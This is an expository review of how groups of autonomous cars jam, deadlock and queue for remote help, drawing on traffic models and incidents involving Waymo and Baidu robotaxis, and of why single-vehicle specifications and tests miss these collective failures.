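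Every car was still obeying its rule. At 20 cars per kilometre, a car on the flowing road passes about every 4 seconds. It occupies the crossing for 0.7 seconds, and the next car's buffer takes up another 2, which leaves about a second and a half. A stopped car accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared needs more than 3 seconds to clear the crossing, so its rule correctly requires it to wait. The cars on the flowing road always find the crossing clear, so their rule correctly has them proceed, and it doesn't require them to make room for a queue. No cars collide, and any waiting car would cross at once if it were alone.

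Channel capture also wastes capacity. At 15 cars per kilometre, about 1,350 cars an hour pass through the junction from the two roads combined. Just above 20 cars per kilometre, only one road flows, and fewer than 900 cars an hour get through. A one-second buffer would raise the limit for smooth alternation to about 24 cars per kilometre, but would leave less margin for error.

The low-density result is weaker than it looks, because the staggered start created the alternating pattern. The simulation shows that the pattern lasts, but not that it would form from any starting position. The rings also keep the winning stream going indefinitely. On a real road, a lull in traffic would eventually let the queue through, though that might take a while in a long rush hour.

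### Gridlock on a grid of streets

The best-known model of crossing traffic in a whole city is the Biham–Middleton–Levine (BML) model, introduced in 1992. *Structure and dynamics in the low-density phase of a two-dimensional cellular automaton* (Hertzberg Rabinovich, Biham and Katzav, 2026) describes its rules. The city is a square grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one car. Half the cars move only to the right and half only downwards. The two groups take turns, as if one traffic light controlled the whole city, and on its turn each car moves forward one cell unless that cell is occupied. Cars that leave one edge of the grid reappear at the opposite edge. The starting positions are random, but the rules determine every move after that.

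At low density, the cars sort themselves into diagonal bands, each containing only one kind of car, and eventually no car has to stop. On a grid 512 cells wide, this happens until cars fill about 31 per cent of the cells. Above that density, the average speed can drop from its maximum to zero, with every car permanently stuck. Hertzberg Rabinovich and colleagues show that perfectly arranged cars can flow freely with two-thirds of the cells full, but cars that start at random don't settle into that arrangement.

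Gridlock occurs when cars wait for one another in a closed chain. A right-moving car may be waiting for a down-moving car, which is waiting for another right-moving car, and so on. In this model the chain leads only right or down, so on a grid with open edges it would end at a car with a clear road. Because the edges are joined, the chain can return to its starting point, and then no car in it can move. Real streets run in all directions, so a chain can close around a single block.

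Austin and Benjamini, in *For what number of cars must self organization occur*, proved that fewer than N/2 cars on a grid N cells wide always reach free flow, and that an arrangement in which no car can move requires at least 2N cars. On the 512-cell-wide grid, those numbers are 256 and 1,024, but the observed transition occurs at about 81,000 cars. Gridlock is therefore possible at very low density but extremely unlikely from a random start. Angel, Holroyd and Martin (2005), in *The Jammed Phase of the Biham-Middleton-Levine Traffic Model*, proved that traffic becomes jammed when nearly every cell is full. Evidence for the transition between these extremes comes mainly from simulations.

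For about a decade, physicists thought that the model had only these two outcomes. In *Geometric structure of coexisting phases found in the Biham-Middleton-Levine traffic model* (2003), D'Souza reported a third on grids wider than 64 cells. Bands of moving cars cross one another, jams form where they meet, and the average speed settles at about two-thirds of the maximum. Some runs stayed in this state for millions of steps and then suddenly jammed or cleared. At the same density, one random start may lead to free flow, another to gridlock and a third to this intermediate state. *Periodic States, Local Effects and Coexistence in the BML Traffic Jam Model* (2007) reports that more than 60 per cent of runs at a density of 0.36 reached disordered intermediate states.

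D'Souza points out that averaging the speeds from separate runs would have produced a smooth curve that hid the three outcomes. Earlier researchers may also have discarded runs that hadn't settled. Anyone who tests a fleet by simulation could make the same mistakes.

The intermediate states depend on the shape of the grid. Olmos and Muñoz (2015), in *Unravelling the puzzling intermediate states in the Biham-Middleton-Levine traffic model*, rotated the grid by 45 degrees to stretch it along or across the overall direction of travel. Grids stretched across that direction jammed at a density of about 0.28, and grids stretched along it jammed at about 0.52. They argue that a square grid shows a mixture of both transitions. Hertzberg Rabinovich and colleagues report that the intermediate states also disappear if cars sometimes skip a move at random, but the sharp transition to gridlock remains.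 The sharp transition is therefore more likely than the intermediate states to have a counterpart in real traffic.

The BML rules do not produce channel capture at a single crossing. In *The Biham-Middleton-Levine traffic model for a single junction*, Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Izkovsky (2018) proved that when one row and one column have equal length and the same density of cars, p, both roads always reach the same speed. That speed is essentially the maximum when p is below 0.5 and 1/(2p) of the maximum above that. A waiting BML car starts instantly and needs only one empty cell, so it can enter any gap in the other stream. Safarov and colleagues' cars needed several seconds to cross. This suggests that channel capture comes from the time a cautious car needs to cross rather than from the crossing itself.

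### Deadlock and livelock between polite cars

Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, gives the example of two autonomous cars approaching each other on a street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. The cars block each other in the gap if both go, and deadlock if both wait.

Cars that block each other in the gap are in what computer scientists call a resource deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* cites four conditions from 1971 that must all hold for one to occur. On a road, these mean that only one car can use a piece of road at a time, each car keeps its piece while waiting for another, nobody can make it give that piece up, and the cars wait for one another in a closed loop. If one car reverses out, the deadlock ends. When two cars wait at opposite ends of the gap,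 each is waiting for the other to act. Neither occupies road the other needs, so this isn't a resource deadlock and clearing the road wouldn't help.

Priority rules can also create a loop. If every driver gives way to the right and cars arrive on three arms of a crossroads, one has no car on its right and can go. If cars arrive on all four arms, each has another on its right, so none can go.

In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that searches for such loops in simulated traffic. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and their predicted paths conflict, and it reports a deadlock if the arrows form a loop. In their example, a car going straight and a car turning left have each stopped for the other. They tested two driving systems, one of which lets cars communicate, and every automated car in a test ran the same system. The tool found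 188.2 deadlock scenarios on average, compared with 58.8 for the best existing method. Deadlocks are therefore easy to provoke, but these numbers don't measure how common they are, because the tool is designed to steer cars into conflict. At least one similar standoff has happened on the road, between robotaxis in Miami Beach.

A time limit on waiting can turn deadlock into livelock. Suppose each car waits for two seconds, then goes unless it detects the other moving. After two seconds both start, detect each other moving, and stop again. If the cars have the same software and began waiting at the same moment, they will repeat this indefinitely. Human drivers would probably fall out of step after a round or two because their reactions vary.

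Small differences between cars don't always prevent deadlock. According to *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), a symmetrical layout can force robots that only react to one another into deadlock, even if they react with different strengths. The robot controller in *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses symmetry as a warning sign. It measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity, and an angle near zero means a deadlock may be coming.

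Random choice can break the symmetry. Suppose two cars each independently go or wait with equal probability in every round. Both go in a quarter of rounds, both wait in another quarter, and exactly one goes in the remaining half, which resolves the conflict. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that the cars are still stuck after ten is less than one in a thousand. With four cars at a crossroads, exactly one goes in only a quarter of rounds, but that share rises to 42 per cent if each car goes with probability 1/4.

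Varga objects that cars must not choose at random in a situation like the narrow street, because both might choose to go. This is a serious problem if the cars can't stop in time once they start, because both end up stuck in the gap. If they can stop, the failed attempt delays them by only a few seconds. Making each car less likely to go reduces the risk that both go, but prolongs the wait.

| Chance that each car goes | Average rounds if both can stop and retry | Chance of ending up stuck if neither can |
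|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 14% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5% |

A random tie-break is therefore reasonable while both cars are still outside the gap and moving slowly. But it does not improve fairness, and an agreed priority rule would settle most encounters without wasted rounds.

### Junctions shared by several makers

Cars from different makers are less likely to keep making the same moves at the same time, because their waiting times differ. But their rules for who goes first may conflict. If one car gives way to whichever arrived first and the other gives way to the car on its right, those rules may give both cars priority, or neither.

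Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, argue that many failures in mixed traffic come from decisions that are "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible". Their example is a crossing without signals, where two automated cars plan conflicting paths. Each car's own safety monitor can take over and prevent a collision, but neither monitor has enough information about the scene to decide which car should yield, so both cars stop and wait in a deadlock.

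The study tested seven driving systems in simulation, sometimes with different systems sharing the road. A roadside unit that monitored the whole scene and overrode only the cars it classified as unsafe reduced safety violations by 88 per cent on average, and it remained effective when the systems were mixed. This supports the study's argument that the cars lack information about the whole junction. But these tests can't establish how often cars from competing companies get stuck on real streets.

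### Can anyone guarantee that every car gets across?

Mariani and colleagues classify coordination methods by how much freedom they leave each vehicle. At one extreme, a central manager tells cars when to cross. At the other, which they call emergent, each car pursues its own goal and reacts to what it can observe, without any agreement. They judge that deploying autonomous cars that cross junctions this way "seems hardly feasible", because the methods often rely on chance and on partial, local information, which makes safety and liveness very hard to guarantee. They point to crowded junctions without signals in many African and Asian cities, where drivers already cross like this, crashes are frequent and crossing times are unpredictable.

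This is a judgement in a survey, not a proof of impossibility. Mariani and colleagues' definitions allow a guarantee to hold with a stated probability or within a stated time, and the random tie-break for two cars meets that standard. The difficulty is extending the guarantee to busy traffic. Safarov and colleagues' cars did not rely on chance and still failed on liveness. Safarov and colleagues conclude that it is extremely challenging to design fixed rules that both prevent collisions and keep traffic moving well over a wide range of demand.

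### Self-interested route choice

When cars choose routes, they also compete for road space, often with vehicles they never meet. Varga uses game theory to argue that if each car picks the best route for itself, nobody can guarantee good traffic overall.

Suppose 1,000 cars travel between two towns. The motorway always takes 20 minutes, while the time on a shortcut rises in proportion to its traffic, up to 20 minutes if everyone uses it. Since the shortcut is never slower, every car takes it, and every trip lasts 20 minutes. If half the cars used the motorway instead, they would still need 20 minutes, but the others would need only 10, so the average would fall to 15. But no car on the shortcut would shorten its own trip by switching, so they all stay there.

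Game theorists call a state like this, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total travel time in equilibrium to the lowest possible total, which here is 20/15, or 4/3. Varga cites a proof that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, so this example reaches the limit.

Live traffic data can remove even this limited assurance. In Varga's model, each car chooses a route when it enters the network, based on conditions at that moment. Cars that enter later may take a faster alternative, catch up with those already on the road and cause congestion where the routes rejoin. Traffic may then fluctuate without reaching equilibrium, and in some cases the cars do worse than they would without live data. Varga says autonomous cars would make this problem more critical, since they always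 act rationally on the available information while people often follow habits. Drivers who already follow a navigation app differ less from autonomous cars in this respect.

The argument concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that selfish routing usually works badly. It also assumes that each car chooses its route selfishly, whereas a company could route its fleet to reduce the fleet's total travel time, though the fleet would still compete with other traffic. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) warns in its full title that "exclusive clubs may form", meaning a group of connected cars might gain by changing routes together even when no single car could gain by changing alone.

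Traffic forecasts help only partly. In one scheme that Varga discusses, cars report their planned routes to a central service, which predicts traffic for those still choosing. Cars that choose at the same moment can't account for one another's decisions, so the fluctuations may continue. Varga cites a proof that the possible harm is limited in a small network with a single stream of cars that choose one after another. He conjectures, without proof, that preventing simultaneous choices would make traffic settle down in larger networks too.

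## What have deployed robotaxi fleets done together?

Groups of robotaxis have blocked streets in several cities, and most reported cases involve Waymo. In the two largest incidents, one failure affected many cars at once. San Francisco had a power cut, and the Chinese company Baidu had a system failure in its Wuhan service. The cars in San Francisco then also delayed one another because they all needed help from the same remote staff. Smaller standoffs at junctions and in narrow streets look more like the result of cars reacting only to one another, but the evidence is mostly short phone videos.

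In each case, the test for interaction is whether a car would have behaved the same way with the other vehicles gone.

### Standoffs between a few cars

In August 2026, Miami New Times reported a standoff between two Waymo cars near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach. It described a 21-second video in which both cars sit motionless at the intersection, apparently trying to turn, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one of the cars turns right. The newspaper could not establish when the standoff happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

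The cars were probably reacting to each other, since a car with a clear junction would normally just turn. But the video doesn't show how the standoff began, and one of the cars may have been waiting for a pedestrian or for an answer from remote staff. It is also unclear whether the car that finally moved had human help, so the incident doesn't show whether the software can resolve such a deadlock alone.

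A longer standoff involving three cars took place in San Francisco's North Beach district on 6 December 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, two Waymo cars on a dead-end street edged so close together that their front ends seemed to touch. A third came from the opposite direction and stopped. All three stood with hazard lights flashing, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) traces the account to a TikTok video.

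Banafa, an AI specialist quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, thought that the cars' safety systems had worked but that the cars handled meeting one another badly. That is plausible, because each car's way out depended on the others. However, if two of them touched, they may have stayed put because they had detected a collision, as a car that had bumped into a parked van might. Interaction would then explain how the cars got into that position but not why they stayed there.

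It can be hard to tell from a video which vehicles in a standoff are blocking which. Al-Sibai's *Group of Waymos Get Confused, Clog Up San Francisco Street* describes a 35-second clip of Waymo cars and an Amazon van. The bystander who filmed it says a Waymo car was trying to get behind the van, while the van was stuck behind a Waymo car. If so, the vehicles were waiting for one another in a loop that included a human driver. California Insider describes what may be the same scene, from a video shared on 15 November 2024, as two Waymo cars stuck behind a van and a third stopped nearby. In that version, the van may simply have been blocking the cars, without any loop.

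### Cars that collect in one place

In May 2026, residents of a cul-de-sac in northwest Atlanta complained that Waymo cars kept driving in, circling and leaving, sometimes above the speed limit. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which relays CBS News reporting, adds that a dozen or more of the cars piled up when residents put up a figure to slow traffic. The article gives no explanation or fix from Waymo.

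The circling and the pile-up may have had different causes. The cars share maps and routing software, so each would probably have entered the cul-de-sac even if it had been the only one in Atlanta. But if Waymo's dispatch system spreads waiting cars around the city according to where the others are, the visits would come from interaction. In the pile-up, the figure may have stopped each car separately, or it may have stopped only the first, which then blocked the rest. A cul-de-sac has only one way out, so a single car stopped near the entrance can trap every car inside.

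The case on Brannan Street in San Francisco is easier to classify. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), a blog post from November, relays a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymo cars in line behind a van. The van had apparently double-parked, and a double solid line kept the Waymo cars from passing it. If that reading is right, this was a common-cause failure, since any of the 23 cars would have waited behind the van even with no other Waymo there. The queue is long because the cars apply the same rule in the same way. Out of 23 human drivers, some would probably have crossed the line, and others might have followed. The source is weak, though, because it is one blogger's interpretation of one driver's video and includes no statement from Waymo.

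Thick fog produced a similar common-cause failure on a residential street in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace neighbourhood. InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* reports that four cars stopped in one lane and a fifth straddled the centre of the road. Each seems to have stopped because of what its own sensors could detect. The fifth may have been trying to get round the other four, in which case interaction between the cars also played some part.

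### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

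In a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that some signals were dark from noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars began to far exceed their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or recall them to the depot.

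Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition, or almost two per car. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

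Those cars obstructed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a stopped Waymo car. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire itself. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Reports from the public peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because a suspension stops new trips but doesn't free cars that are already stuck.

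The power cut and the cautious software were a common cause of the requests, since a Waymo car alone in the city might also have asked for confirmation at a dark signal. But that car would have received a prompt answer. The long waits came from interaction between cars that might have been kilometres apart, because each request delayed the answers to the requests queued behind it.

The timing supports this explanation. Signals had been dark for up to five hours before the trouble began, so dark signals alone weren't enough to strand the fleet. But the explanation is incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, so some cars may have been unable to reach the staff. Waymo also says that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

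Waymo said in December that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that it was adapting them to the fleet's current size. By the end of January, it had an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described further changes, including more training for its hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems.

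### How remote assistance couples cars that never meet

At the same hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, and each operator takes half a minute to handle a request. Together, the operators can answer 40 requests a minute. If each moving car needs help once every 30 minutes, the fleet sends about 27 requests a minute, and nearly every car gets an answer at once.

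Now suppose a power cut triples the rate, so that each moving car needs help every 10 minutes. At first the fleet sends 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the operators can answer, and the queue grows. It stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new requests. Once half the fleet is waiting, the 400 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, which the operators can just handle. Each car that stops then waits 10 minutes for half a minute of help.

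In that calculation, the cars affect one another only through the queue. On a real street, a waiting car is also an obstacle. Other robotaxis come up behind it, can't work out how to get past, and ask for help too. To include this, suppose there is no power cut, but every waiting car raises the rate at which each moving car needs help by 1 per cent of its normal value. With W cars waiting, the number of requests per minute is

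(800 − W)(1 + W/100)/30

The first bracket falls as more cars wait, because fewer are left to send requests. The second rises, because there are more obstacles.

| Cars waiting | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 40 | Shrinks |
| 50 | 38 | 40 | Shrinks |
| 63 | 40 | 40 | Could go either way |
| 100 | 47 | 40 | Grows |
| 350 | 68 | 40 | Grows |
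| 637 | 40 | 40 | Settles here |

In this fleet of 800 cars, a disturbance that leaves 50 waiting clears up by itself, but one that leaves 80 waiting grows until about 640 are stuck, even if its original cause has ended. The fleet's normal state is therefore metastable, like traffic that flows well until someone brakes too hard.

Clearing the queue takes more effort than preventing it. Twenty operators are enough on an ordinary day, but it would take 34 to clear the queue from any starting point. The company could instead take about 210 cars off the road or halve the number of requests each car sends. Waymo's changes after the power cut follow the same logic. Marking a blacked-out region reduces the requests per car, and an early alert gives managers time to act while the queue is still short.

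Waymo's account confirms the first part of this mechanism, that too many requests produce long waits. The second part, that waiting cars cause further requests, is plausible but unproven. Waymo acknowledges that its waiting cars added to congestion and that congestion caused some of the recorded stops, so both links of the loop were present. But Waymo hasn't published how many of the evening's requests came from cars held up by other robotaxis, so we can't tell whether the loop was strong enough to keep the queue going.

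### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

Remote assistance may also have played a part the following summer, when Waymo cars were stranded as crowds left the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after the Independence Day fireworks. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while a witness who filmed them counted about 20 and *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports around a dozen. Some cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that clearing them took several hours.

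Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. In a fuller statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, it also mentioned unplanned road closures and said its roadside team had worked quickly to remove the cars. It said it was always looking for ways to handle major disruptions better, but named no specific change.

Many people in the area lost phone service. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 stuck cars at once. A lost connection is a common cause that would strand even a single car, whereas a shortage of assistants strands cars only when many need help together. Neither Koopman's comments nor Waymo's statements establish which of the two occurred that night.

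The traffic jam certainly came from interaction, but most of the vehicles leaving a fireworks display presumably had human drivers, and there would have been a jam without any robotaxis. It is harder to tell how much the Waymo cars added to it. A slow queue still moves, but a car with a flat battery blocks everyone behind it, and it can also keep other electric cars waiting until their batteries run down. Gazetteer SF mentions Waymo cars stuck in a roundabout, where vehicles could easily form a closed loop with each one blocking the next. Someone could check whether they did by using videos of the scene to work out which way each car was trying to go.

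### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped on main roads and elevated motorways across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, and they reported no injuries. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters story in The Standard, a traffic officer puts the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

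One passenger told Jiemian News that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours after the car stopped on an elevated ring road, and that calls to customer service went unanswered (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). About half an hour after stopping, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Another passenger, however, reached an operator within seconds and was able to get out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese financial technology site's report on the later restart.

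The most detailed explanation is in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) published to mark a hundred days since the stoppage. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and says they lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports that several drivers ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. Baidu hasn't confirmed this explanation. In early September, 金融科技日报 reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

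If the explanation is right, the stoppage was a common-cause failure, because a car that stops when it loses its connection would do so even on an empty road. The unanswered calls suggest that passengers then competed for too few support staff, as the cars did in San Francisco, but the same network fault might have cut the calls off.

The Wuhan stoppage is the closest real event to the hack that Vivek and colleagues simulated, in which disabled cars blocked a road by lining up across all its lanes. Nothing so severe seems to have happened in Wuhan, where Zhang describes other drivers steering around the stopped cars. That fits the simulation, because in a city of Wuhan's size a hundred cars would be a far smaller share of traffic than the share at which simulated traffic flow dropped substantially.

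Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day and resumed it in some outer districts in early August. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences nationwide. A proposed mandatory standard, finished in June, would require a car to handle a situation with its own systems when communications are unreliable or remote assistance fails. That would remove the common cause that 凤凰网科技 describes, if the car can do something safer than stop in its lane.

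### Gaps in the public record

These events are hard to count because the available figures use different units. California's regulator defines a "stoppage event" as one car that stands for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help, so twenty cars stuck together count as twenty unlinked events. The filmed part of the Miami Beach standoff lasted only 21 seconds, so it would not count under California's rules.

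San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 incident records mention more than one autonomous vehicle. A single incident can include any number of cars, so the city's 42 can't be converted into Waymo's 1,593 or the reverse. The agency expects its figure to be far too low because staff put their main duties ahead of paperwork in an emergency.

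Counts of stops are easy to confuse with counts of cars. SFCTA states that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the power cut, but only 829 were in the area. The larger figure is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

Operators also keep much of the detail to themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops from a public conference on 9 January. It released the total three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. San Francisco still has no access to the time, place and length of each stop, which would show whether cars stopped in clusters and whether one stop led to the next.

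Videos fill some of the gap, but people film and share what is odd or funny. A row of empty cars is more likely to attract attention than the same number of stalled cars scattered across a city, even if the scattered cars cause more delay. Some cases rest on one person's account, such as that of a driver in Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, who describes waiting 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymo cars that would not move. None of this evidence is enough to estimate how often robotaxis obstruct one another per million kilometres, or whether they do so more than human drivers.

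The videos and the official counts also focus on stopped cars. A robotaxi that brakes slightly harder than the car ahead, or settles at the same speed as the car in the next lane, isn't counted as a stoppage and gives people nothing worth filming. The lack of reports of stop-and-go waves or entrainment among robotaxis is therefore only weak evidence that they don't occur.

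## Why do specifications and tests of single vehicles miss these behaviours?

A driving system can meet every requirement its maker wrote and still take part in a jam or a standoff. Sometimes nobody wrote the relevant requirement, or engineers checked cars in pairs when the problem arises only with three or more. Other requirements hold for each car but not for the traffic as a whole. Even when engineers know which collective behaviour they want to rule out, they may be unable to rule it out for every possible number of cars. The usual tests also put only one automated car on the road.

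### Requirements nobody wrote

Rushby imagines engineers who verify each component of a system, assemble them, and verify that the result has the properties they require, P, Q and R. The system then fails in service because of another property, S, that nobody thought of. Rushby calls S an unanticipated requirement. The engineers would have found the fault if they had tried to verify S.

For an ACC system, P might set a minimum gap, Q might limit how hard the car brakes, and R might let the driver take over at any time. All three concern one car. S might require that a slowdown at the front of a line not grow into a stop at the back. An engineer could examine everything the car measures and controls and still not arrive at S, because "line" and "grow" don't describe anything in a single car. Rushby likewise says that S may need the language of the whole system, not that of its components.

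Engineers often discover such requirements by watching a system run. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe a factory delivery vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears out the floor or the grass. Engineers can easily require the vehicle to vary its path once someone has noticed the wear. One vehicle alone would cause it, so this isn't emergent behaviour in the sense used here, but the requirement was just as hard to foresee.

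A program can search thousands of simulated runs for jams if someone has defined a jam, but Harel and colleagues think that software can't detect unexpected behaviour without an adequate specification of what counts as unexpected. They also point out that engineers have no agreed way to write a formal trouble ticket for a pattern that a person has seen but the specification doesn't cover.

The problem extends to official approval. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. It adds that it is unclear even how to establish the specifications for certifying an autonomous system.

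### Interactions nobody considered

Rushby's other source of failure is an unanticipated interaction. Suppose engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, C may disturb the dealings between A and B, so that P fails even though every component is working correctly. In logical notation,

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

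where ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "guarantees".

Suppose robotaxis A and B share a remote operator. A must get an answer from the operator within 30 seconds, and the two cars must never collide. A test of A with the operator confirms the first requirement, and a test of the two cars on a track confirms the second. On the street, B asks the operator for help first, with a problem that takes five minutes, so A waits five minutes. The track test couldn't reveal this delay because it measured only the distance between the cars.

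Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. Twenty makes of car form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and software versions and human drivers add more combinations.

One of Rushby's examples is the mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They descended, and so did the other crew, following their own system's instruction. Either source of advice alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart.

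According to Rushby, interactions like these are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Road regulators can certify a complete car but not the traffic as a whole, because the vehicles in it change from minute to minute.

Separating the cars' software doesn't remove the problem either, because the cars can still affect each other through the road. Engineers can stop one program from overwriting another's memory, but Rushby notes that systems remain vulnerable to pathways through the physical equipment, such as Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck a Concorde's wing, rupturing a fuel tank and causing a fatal fire.

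### Which properties add up

Every car in a gridlock obeys the rule "never collide". The group has safety but lacks liveness, the property that the cars eventually get through. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes an agent's invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, from its transient goals, such as parking, and argues that an agent must pursue both. However, four cars stuck at a crossroads already pursue both, since each is trying to cross without hitting anything.

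The usual method of combining guarantees, called assume–guarantee reasoning, explains why safety is easier to secure than progress. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby outlines how one component guarantees a property if its surroundings guarantee another, and engineers then look for a second component that guarantees the property the first one relies on.

Suppose each of two cars guarantees not to cause a collision as long as the other has kept its own guarantee so far. For a collision to happen, one car would have to break its guarantee first, but neither can, because the other has kept its guarantee until that moment. Together the two guarantees therefore rule out a collision, even though the reasoning looks circular.

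Suppose each car guarantees that it will enter a narrow street once the other has gone through. If both wait forever, neither breaks its guarantee, because neither car ever goes through. The argument about who breaks the guarantee first doesn't apply here, since there is no moment at which waiting becomes a violation.

Some properties of single cars do carry over to groups:

| What holds for each car | What follows for the group |
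|---|---|
| It never collides, whatever the traffic | There are no collisions |
| It never exceeds the speed limit | The average speed is within the limit |
| It never enlarges a small ripple of any frequency | No line of such cars enlarges one, however long the line |
| It stays within 0.1 seconds of its set time gap | Nothing: a slowdown may still grow along the line |
| It crosses an empty junction promptly | Nothing: the cars may block one another |
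| It gets remote help in seconds when alone | Nothing: the cars may queue for help |

The third row holds because amplifications multiply along a line of cars, and numbers no larger than 1 can't have a product above 1. Engineers can therefore secure string stability, a collective property, with a requirement on each car. Requiring each car to keep close to its set gap doesn't ensure string stability.

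### Local goals and an unknown remainder

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, tried to find out how much of a system-wide goal local goals can cover. "No collision" means nothing to a brake controller, which deals only in pressures and decelerations. As Rushby describes their proposal, engineers give each component a goal of its own and look for a set that is equivalent to the system goal:

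G ⇔ g₁ and g₂ and … and gₙ and X

Here G is the system goal, the g's are the local goals, and X is the unknown remainder that the local goals leave out. The aim is to make X as small as possible.

Black and Koopman applied their method to a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals while it ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system goals but missed others, which Black and Koopman take as evidence that the subsystem goals did not fully cover the system goals. Monitoring both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that might otherwise have been missed.

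Rushby objects that the proposal seems to rest on "an impoverished view of how local goals compose when components interact". The formula treats each goal as something a component achieves or fails to achieve, and joins the goals with "and". But in the robotaxi example, whether A gets an answer in 30 seconds depends on what C is doing. X then consists of interactions among parts already on the list, so engineers couldn't find it as a missing part and add it.

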